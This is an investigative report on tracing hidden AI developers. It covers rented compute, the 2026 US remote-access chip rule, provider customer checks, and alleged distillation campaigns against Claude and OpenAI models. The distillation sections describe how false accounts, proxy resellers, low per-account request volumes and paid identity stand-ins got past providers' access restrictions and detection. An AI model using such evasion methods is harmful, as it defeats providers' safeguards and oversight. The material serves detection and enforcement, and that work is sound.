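In another case the warning came from a finished product. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC in an Ascend 910B, an AI processor sold by the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US restrictions took effect. It told the US government about the discovery and suspended deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the silicon. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

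A better ownership check would probably not have caught this order. Sophgo was a working company with its own products, and its known business ties were to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. A compliance officer could have traced Sophgo's shareholders to the individuals who ultimately owned it without finding Huawei. The officer might have learned more by asking an engineer why a company of Sophgo's size wanted such a large AI processor and who would buy it.

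TSMC could identify the customer because it makes each chip from the customer's own design, so it could match the chip to an order. Nvidia's processors are the same whoever buys them, so an investigator who found one in a forbidden data centre would need its serial number to trace the buyer. A teardown also comes late, since outsiders could not open the processor until Huawei put it on sale. If a covert agent project kept its machines to itself, TechInsights would be unable to buy one to take apart.

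## Identify the customer behind rented computing

When a developer rents its computing, shipping records lead only as far as the data centre. The data centre's operator may be open about owning the machines yet know little about who logs in to them.

### Who stands between the chips and the tenant

The owner of a cluster often rents all of it to a cloud company, which sells time on it to a reseller with its own customers. Each firm knows the customer it bills, but the last customer in the chain may be training a model for someone else without any firm further up needing to know.

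The provider's allocation records are the best place to start, because they show which chips each account used and when. An investigator can also use them to check a reseller. If the provider billed a reseller for 1,000 chips last month and the reseller can name customers for only 300, someone unnamed may have used the other 700. Usage logs or power readings should show whether those chips sat idle instead.

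Login addresses are weaker evidence, because engineers travel and many companies route their staff's traffic through another country. Requests for technical support are useful because chips in a large cluster fail regularly, and the person who reports a fault to the provider is often an engineer who runs the work. The contract, by contrast, may carry only the signature of a reseller's director.

### Open and concealed renting abroad

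Before November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, including in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes. But BIS (2026) confirmed in May that they had needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to buy the same chips for their own foreign sites.

A company could rent computing power openly, as a deal in Jakarta shows. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million. Indosat's customer for the chips was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company that said it complied with US export rules and did no military research. An investigator could have quickly identified INF Tech by asking Indosat who the tenant was.

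In August 2024 the same newspaper had described a concealed arrangement in which Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, raised money from investors in Dubai and the United States and put more than 300 servers with H100 chips into a data centre in Brisbane. Three weeks later, a company in Beijing was using them. In this part of the market, some contracts were recorded on a blockchain, a public digital ledger that identified the parties only by strings of letters and numbers, and the customers paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said even he might not know who a buyer was. He and others said Chinese companies often dealt through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

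Such a ledger records payments without names. If the tenant bought its cryptocurrency at an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court order to the exchange may reveal the tenant's name, which the chip owner never had.

A customer who rents computing through an intermediary isn't necessarily hidden. Reuters found in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. The university bought the account through a Chinese reseller, but the purchase appeared in a public tender document. Searching tenders for cloud purchases, as C4ADS did for chips, can therefore identify some customers.

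BIS now disputes how much of this renting was lawful. The older control, section 744.23 of the export regulations, covers chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China or another listed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS, in the preamble to its November rule, maintains that these words always covered purchases such a company makes directly or indirectly, as well as data centres where it is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the computing. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

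The wording allows that reading, but other evidence points against it. The example in BIS's regulation is a Chinese cloud provider abroad, which would be running the machines rather than renting them. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority to control remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable".

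Under BIS's interpretation, the legality of the Jakarta deal could be in question if INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing. An investigator who finds an older rental like this should record its dates and the customer's share of the computing, and describe its legality as disputed.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in the Federal Register (document 2026-23529) on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule "that was not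 written by BIS".

The main provision is a new section 744.24. It requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if the sender knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

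Law firms differ on how computing counts toward the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to one covered company, while WilmerHale says BIS counts the combined computing that all covered companies receive at a site. Ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100 chips each would together exceed the limit, although none would alone. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a careful operator will count all covered tenants at a site together.

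**Indirect access.** The control also covers computing used through an intermediary. BIS's preamble gives the example of a customer from an unlisted country who trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to it. (The rule uses "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence.) A Singapore start-up with only Singaporean owners could therefore bring its data centre under the rule by taking on a client in Shanghai. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that suppliers may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

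**Linked data centres.** The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if they aren't physically connected. If two linked sites each give the same Chinese tenant 400 H100 chips, the total is 800 and the operator needs a licence. When the same tenant rents chips at two sites, the investigator should ask for the job logs, which show whether a single job ran on both.

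**Later changes of use.** A data centre that starts to provide computing above the limit to covered companies comes under the rule even if it receives no new chips, because BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission. Whoever holds the machines must get that permission, even if they had no part in importing them, and American operators are not exempt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement. An investigator should ask for that notice, because an operator who has received it can't easily claim ignorance.

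The supplier must obtain and record information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. This goes further than the suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers only ownership. National Law Review (2026) describes a data centre's failure to provide enough information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Holland & Knight describe a more severe consequence, a presumption that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Either way, the data centre's silence no longer protects the supplier. But the supplier still relies on the data centre's checks, and a data centre deceived by its tenant will unknowingly pass on false information.

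Data centres that provided "significant" computing to covered companies before the rule was published must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS has not defined "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million limit. WilmerHale also notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift for the operator. Anyone who wants to call a tenancy that continues without a licence after that date a violation will therefore need legal advice first. The licence applications should give BIS a list of Chinese tenants that it has never had.

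**Recommender systems.** A data centre needs no licence for computing that it provides solely for a "commercial recommender system", if someone files a report with BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products or content, as online shops and social networks do. The exemption excludes anything designed or used to generate new content. The system must be both designed and used only for recommendations, so a shop that also runs a chatbot on the same rented cluster would not qualify. An investigator can compare the report with the tenant's business. For example, a company with a few thousand users has no obvious need for hundreds of chips to rank products.

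A separate change to section 742.6 requires a licence for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the use. BIS considers diversion more likely there, and the government can add further countries. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Each report gives the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, product, quantity and date. These reports could be a good source for tracing chips, but they don't list the tenants who will later rent the chips. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Other firms' summaries omit it, so anyone shipping there should check the regulation itself.

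The rule may face a court challenge. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of it, given that BIS had sought a new statute. The requirement to get a licence before shipping chips is probably the safest part, because BIS has long controlled goods by end use. The duties on foreign operators that only rent out machines they already own look more vulnerable.

### What 750 chips can compute

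The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, or 760 using the chip's more exact TPP of 15,800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reported an older White House estimate that equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which is also about 15,800 TPP each.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A Blackwell chip of the kind in the Jakarta racks has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them would reach it. The whole Jakarta order came to about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the limit.

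To estimate what a tenant could train, an investigator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the time in seconds. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so 40 per cent is a reasonable share. For 750 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, 90 days give

750 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

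The table compares this with three known models. Epoch AI estimated the figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the model's size and the amount of training text that its Chinese developer published.

| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| 750 H100 chips for 90 days | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 750 H100 chips for a year | 9.4 × 10^24 |
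| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 |

A tenant at the limit has far too few chips to train a leading model from scratch. To match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days, a tenant would need about 160,000 H100 chips, more than 200 times the limit. The largest training runs of 2026 may have used more compute, but developers rarely publish the numbers.

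A tenant with 750 chips could still train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours for V3, on chips that compute as fast as the H100, which would take about 155 days on 750 chips. That total leaves out earlier experiments, which can use a great deal of computing. A covert agent project might need much less, because it could start from a model with published weights and train it further. The limit also applies only to capacity at any one time, so a patient tenant can stay below it and accumulate computing over a longer period.

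WilmerHale calls the limit low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have allowed more than twice as much without a licence. Faegre Drinker (2025) puts that allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient. The comparison is loose, because the allowance was for chips sent to buyers outside the embargoed countries, while the new limit is for Chinese and other listed tenants. A low limit seems defensible given what DeepSeek achieved with so few chips, though it will also affect ordinary businesses.

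### Know-your-customer checks by computing providers

The November rule depends on where a tenant's parent company is headquartered, so it would not expose a forbidden project run by a company from an unlisted country. It also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because no chip leaves the country or changes use abroad. A general requirement that computing providers know their customers could cover both cases.

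*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the first full proposal for such a scheme. It is based on banking rules that require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. The US government would work with industry to set a computing threshold that covers developers of the most advanced models but excludes most other customers, and would adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a seller loses control of a chip on delivery, whereas a provider can measure how much computing a customer uses and suspend the account at any time.

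The Biden administration took up part of the idea within weeks. An executive order in October 2023 led the Commerce Department to propose a rule in January 2024 that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. They would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses used to access the account. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a final rule.

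*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposed a wider role for cloud providers. The providers would secure models and data, keep records, verify what customers told the authorities and, in some cases, enforce the rules by cutting off access.

American rules have since made customer checks a condition of getting chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, requires recipients to have checks that prevent unauthorised remote access, and requires licence applicants to list remote end users. The November rule extends the idea to foreign data centres through their suppliers.

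#### What a provider can see

A provider can use four kinds of evidence: the tenant's identity, its payments, the size of its cluster and its pattern of use.

An identity check is the most familiar check and, on its own, the easiest to pass, since any registered company can supply a certificate and a director's passport. The register may list the correct owner while it remains unclear who runs the company, as with Megaspeed. A provider should therefore also ask who will lead the technical work. A real research group can name an engineer whose career others can confirm, but a company that only passes on access may have no one to name.

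When someone other than the tenant pays, the provider should ask why. Parent companies and investors often pay a start-up's bills, and a loan agreement or group structure chart will usually explain the payment. If several supposedly unrelated tenants have the same payer, the provider should count their chips together.

The provider knows exactly how many chips a tenant rents, but how the tenant wants them connected often reveals more about their intended use. Training a large model usually requires hundreds of chips on one fast network for weeks. A company that uses a finished model to answer customers' questions can mostly use small, separate groups of chips. A tenant that describes itself as a customer-service business but insists on 700 chips on one network should be able to explain why.

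A provider can test that explanation against patterns of use. A chatbot for shoppers is busy during the day and quiet at night, but a training run keeps its chips near full power around the clock, apart from short pauses. The provider can see this from power and network readings without opening the tenant's files. But weather models and drug simulations also run steadily, and some agent training runs the model through practice tasks, which can look like ordinary service. The readings narrow down the kind of work but don't identify who benefits from it.

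#### Objections to the checks

Customers keep trade secrets on rented machines, and many would object to a provider looking through their files. None of the four kinds of evidence requires this, and most of it is already in the provider's billing system. The objection is still partly valid, because a rival could use a year of usage records to work out when a company was preparing a new model. Providers should keep these records themselves and hand them over only when an authority has a legal basis for asking.

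The cost of the checks depends mainly on the threshold. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 750 chips for 90 days cost

750 × 2,160 hours × $2 ≈ $3.2 million.

A few days of a compliance officer's time would add very little to the cost of a contract that size. The same checks would be a serious burden on a student who rents eight chips for a weekend, so a sensible scheme would exempt rentals that small. Small providers have a stronger objection, because they would need trained staff even if they had only one large customer. A shared checking service could reduce their costs.

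Providers also fear losing customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. If only one country imposed the checks, some tenants would leave, which is why Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt the same scheme. The November rule partly answers this objection for Chinese tenants, since its duties apply to American-controlled chips in any foreign data centre. A tenant could still move to a provider that uses Chinese-made chips, but it would have to adapt its software to them, which an honest company is unlikely to do just to avoid naming its owner.

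## Find the client behind data orders, model accounts and recruiters

A covert agent project needs training data and engineers as well as computing. Buying data and hiring engineers leave no shipments to trace, so an investigator depends largely on the people who did the work. They often can't name the client, usually for innocent reasons.

### What developers buy to train an agent

Much agent training starts with recorded human work. Someone reconciles a ledger or books a trip while software records the screen, clicks and keystrokes, and the agent learns to imitate the recording. The agent also practises such tasks thousands of times in training environments. Programs score its attempts, but they can't judge every task, so developers also pay accountants, lawyers and programmers to grade the agent's work.

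A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This is common and often done openly. For example, Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a paper that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

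Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit the people who record and grade tasks, while start-ups such as Mechanize build environments. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing The Information, that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. An order for environments is better evidence of a buyer's plans than an order for chips, because servers have many uses, while an environment full of office tasks is useful only for training or testing an agent. However, the buyer might be a bank that wants to automate its back office.

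### Why a withheld client name is weak evidence

Data vendors commonly give projects code names and don't tell workers who the client is, because competitors could learn from the tasks what a developer's models can't yet do. Someone who grades answers at home may know only the vendor that pays them. An investigator who treated this secrecy as suspicious would suspect nearly every lawful project.

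Contractors for Scale AI told Business Insider in June 2025 that they could sometimes identify the client behind a code name, for example from a logo left in the instructions or by asking the chatbot what it was. An investigator should therefore ask data workers for their instructions, screenshots and project dates. Like the engineers who designed buildings for Libya without knowing the client, they may also remember requirements that few customers would have.

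Whether the vendor knows the client matters more than whether its workers do. A vendor with the developer's name in its contract can give that name to an authority, even if 500 workers have never heard it. Some vendors take orders through a consultancy or another data company and don't know who will train on the result. That is also normal, but the investigator then has to compare who paid, whose cloud storage account received the files, and who tested them. Training data usually has faults, and the person who writes to complain about them is often an engineer at the company that uses the data. If a small consultancy placed the order but questions about the data came from specialists at another firm, the investigator should ask what that firm is building.

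### How Anthropic linked 24,000 accounts to three companies

The best-documented case of hidden access to training data involves Claude's outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using false accounts to get around this restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on skills that AI agents need, such as writing code and using software tools.

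The companies allegedly reached Claude through proxy services, intermediaries that open accounts and resell access to them. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. On average, each of the 24,000 accounts sent

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 requests.

A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so an average account would not have stood out. Anthropic had to look for connections between accounts. It describes hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, though any single variation might seem harmless.

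The evidence tying the accounts to a particular company varies. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic says data attached to the requests led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the same kind of data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. It also saw nearly half of the traffic switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

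A shared payment method shows that the accounts had the same payer, but that payer might be a proxy service with many customers. The timing is also weak evidence on its own, because many honest customers switch to a new model on the day it comes out. The data linking accounts to named employees is much stronger, because it identifies someone at the developer and not just the proxy. An employee could have been using an account privately, but that would not easily explain millions of coordinated requests.

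Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims because the company has not published the underlying records. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its account is best treated as an allegation by a party with unusually direct access to the evidence. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

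### The accusations since February

Anthropic published much larger counts in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives the alleged figures for five companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one group, and a second group |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day episode |
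| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The totals in the table cover very different lengths of time. Alibaba's averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek's almost 900,000, so their daily rates were much closer than their totals. The counts also grew as the investigation went on. In June, Anthropic had attributed about 28 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

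At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 each. A per-account usage limit might catch that. But in the Moonshot episode, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days, which is fewer than six a day each and fewer than many students send.

Anthropic says those 300,000 requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly forwarded their questions to Claude, displayed the answers as Kimi's and saved some of them for training. An investigator could check this kind of claim by making a test purchase, sending the service a request that contains an invented phrase, and asking Anthropic whether the phrase appeared in its logs and under which account. Anthropic does not say whether it ran such a test.

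Attribution is harder when several developers share a proxy service. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who has tied an account to one company still has to work out who sent each request.

Other American developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee in February that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid their source, according to Tech Digest. Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models, Just Security reports. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a July attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer.

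OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users, about four each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. It linked the core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but was not sure all the users were working together. It did not disclose how many requests succeeded or how many users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection.

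The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further the same month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies may have relied partly on the American developers' records, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

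Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been out since the start of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but showing that one particular model was copied from another requires better evidence than this list.

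#### What the accused companies and China have said

In July, before Anthropic's September report, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from original changes to its architecture and denied that distillation was responsible. The statement does not address the false accounts. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's questions, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*.

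China's commerce ministry replied to the security agencies that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, The Insider reports in *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The state-run Global Times had already disputed the June accusation against Alibaba in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back a competitor. Tian formerly headed a research institute at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, which Anthropic accused in September.

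The best support from outside the American companies is indirect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, cites a person familiar with Z.ai who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying on distillation to some degree. The source is anonymous, but the claim did not come from a rival. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations separately told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in their progress, alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

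None of these accusations comes from a court case. Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Opening accounts with stolen payment cards is a crime in most places. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that covert distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions or a place on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed nobody for that reason by mid-October.

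### Resold access and resold transcripts

Most people who use a proxy service have nothing to do with a covert project. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a large and fairly open market in which Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists buy access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Some businesses supply accounts, others run the proxy, and resellers find the customers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, and most participants never deal directly with one another. As in the chip trade, a reseller may therefore be unable to identify people two steps away.

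Every request and answer passes through the proxy, so its operator can save them. A programmer's session with a coding agent is valuable training data because it contains a real problem, the agent's attempts and often a solution that the programmer accepted. In *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, Qian reports that Chinese developers told her some operators sell these transcripts. She found no proof of systematic sales and warns that her findings rest largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

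Anthropic alleges that SenseTime made one such purchase, buying transcripts of Claude from data vendors and training on them. The vendors had got the transcripts from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. SenseTime may not have hidden its name from the vendors, but the users were not told that their conversations were for sale.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax built a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose its link to MiniMax. If so, the company was a front with a working business. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax used it to collect training data. That is a reasonable inference, but the service may leave out Chinese models because customers in China can get them without a proxy. Anthropic does not name the company or give its evidence for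 who owns it. The company's bank records, server bills and payroll could show whether MiniMax controls it, and its storage accounts could show where the transcripts went.

Neither allegation, nor any other case described here, proves that a front company bought agent training data for a hidden developer. A lack of proven cases would be weak evidence of how often this happens. Selling such data is usually lawful, and a vendor that has been paid has no reason to complain, so police and prosecutors rarely have reason to look for the buyer.

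If an investigator finds a set of transcripts, its label may not identify the model that produced them. Qian reports that researchers at a German security institute audited 17 proxy services and found that some had substituted other models for the ones they advertised. Proxy versions sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test, compared with almost 84 per cent for the official version. A file labelled "Claude" might likewise contain a much weaker model's answers, so possessing it would not show that anyone had copied Claude.

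### Engineers recruited through other companies in Taiwan

A developer may also hide its name from the engineers it hires. Taiwan has pursued many such cases because mainland Chinese companies can't do business or openly recruit there without the Taiwanese government's approval.

In March 2021, prosecutors in New Taipei alleged that Bitmain, a Chinese company that makes cryptocurrency mining machines and has ties to Sophgo, had used two local firms, WiseCore and IC Link, to hire engineers for work on AI chips. Both firms appeared to be ordinary Taiwanese technology companies.

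Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau announced in March 2025 that it was investigating 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegal recruitment. Its agents had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. The bureau said that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had used a company in Samoa to set up a Taiwanese subsidiary that looked like an investment from a third country. SMIC did not respond to Reuters at the time, and all of these claims remain allegations.

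A company that hires engineers creates more records than one that buys data, because it pays salaries every month, enrols its staff in social insurance and usually rents an office. An investigator can find out where the salary money comes from and ask the engineers who interviewed them, whose email system they used and where they sent finished designs. Many foreign companies run design offices and cover all their costs, so an office with 50 engineers and no customers is not suspicious in itself. But an honest one can name the parent company that pays, and someone at that company can confirm what the engineers are designing.

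Taiwan's approval rule makes a concealed Chinese employer unlawful even if the work is harmless. In a country without such a rule, the same arrangement might be legal, so an investigator looking for a forbidden AI project would need evidence about the work itself. The engineers are a good source of that evidence.

### The consultancies that approached dismissed US officials

In early 2025 the US government dismissed thousands of employees, and several little-known consultancies began advertising for people with government experience. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, concluded that the consultancies belonged to one network of sham consulting and recruitment firms. He said the network was also seeking AI researchers.

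Reuters reported Lesser's findings in March 2025. When it tried to reach the companies, calls went unanswered, addresses were false, and job advertisements had disappeared from LinkedIn. The websites of four companies shared an IP address with the website of Smiao Intelligence, a Chinese internet services firm whose site went offline while Reuters was reporting. Lesser thought the approach resembled earlier Chinese intelligence operations. Reuters could not determine whether the Chinese government was involved or whether the companies had recruited anyone. The Chinese embassy said it knew nothing about the companies.

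A shared internet address is about as weak a link as a shared office address, because a hosting company may put thousands of unrelated websites on one server. The researcher therefore needs to count the other sites there. Four consultancies that share a server with only one other company are probably connected, and text copied from one site to another would make this more likely. The false addresses are stronger evidence that the businesses were not what they claimed to be, but they don't reveal who was behind them. To find that out, an investigator would need records of who paid for the server or the LinkedIn advertisements, and getting those normally takes a court order.

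### North Korean workers who hide from their employers

North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, and their government takes much of the pay. In the cases above, the worker may not know the real employer, but here the employer's name is public and the investigator has to find out who is doing the work.

A helper in the United States often receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home, so that the worker appears to log in from there. Christina Chapman ran such an operation in Arizona. She pleaded guilty in February 2025 and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison that July. According to the US Justice Department, her scheme placed workers at 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million.

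In June 2025, US prosecutors alleged that helpers in some of these schemes had also set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make the workers seem to belong to real American businesses. The workers allegedly got jobs at more than 100 US companies. One worker was accused of taking export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A covert developer interested in another company's methods could hide a worker in the same way.

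KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the worker was using a real person's stolen identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when the worker's new laptop began loading malicious software. Identity checks for model accounts have a similar weakness. Qian describes agents who recruit people in lower-income countries to pass these checks for someone else. A genuine passport shows that its holder exists, but not that the holder will do the job or use the account.

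An employer can compare the photo on the identity document with the person who appears on video each week, and can require new staff to collect their laptops in person. If a laptop has to go to an address that isn't on the employee's documents, the employer should ask why and perhaps hold a second video call, though the reason may be innocent, such as a house move or a stay with relatives. It is much harder to explain why the laptops of several supposedly unrelated employees run at the same address.

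### What a data vendor, a platform or a job candidate can check

A data vendor can ask who will train on its data and write the answer into the contract. If the buyer is a reseller that wants to protect its customer list, the vendor can offer to share the client's name with only a few compliance staff. The contract can also forbid resale without permission. A determined buyer can still lie, but investigators will then have a signed statement to compare with the payment and the account that received the files. A vendor should be especially careful when the customer wants environments for highly autonomous work but can't provide an engineer to discuss them on a call.

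A platform that sells access to a model can see far more. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, traffic on the scale of a large company, and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, also mentions large numbers of accounts created at the same moment. An honest start-up launching a product may do some of these things. The platform can easily ask the start-up to explain its traffic, and the start-up should be able to show the product.

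A platform relying on these signs would miss campaigns that send only a few requests from each of thousands of accounts, as in the Moonshot episode and OpenAI's July case. To find those, it has to compare payment methods, wording and timing across accounts. It also needs to exchange findings with other platforms, because a developer can split its requests among several providers so that no single one sees the pattern.

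Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused accounts to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it does not serve. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. Like BIS's Affiliates Rule, the ownership rule misses companies controlled by someone who doesn't own them, and a selfie can't show that the user is a paid stand-in. Klein told CNBC that stopping the abuse completely would be very hard but slowing it down was worth the effort.

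The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected accounts so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly flagged by the platform could then get worse answers without knowing why or being able to object. Asking for identification first is fairer and creates a record that investigators can use.

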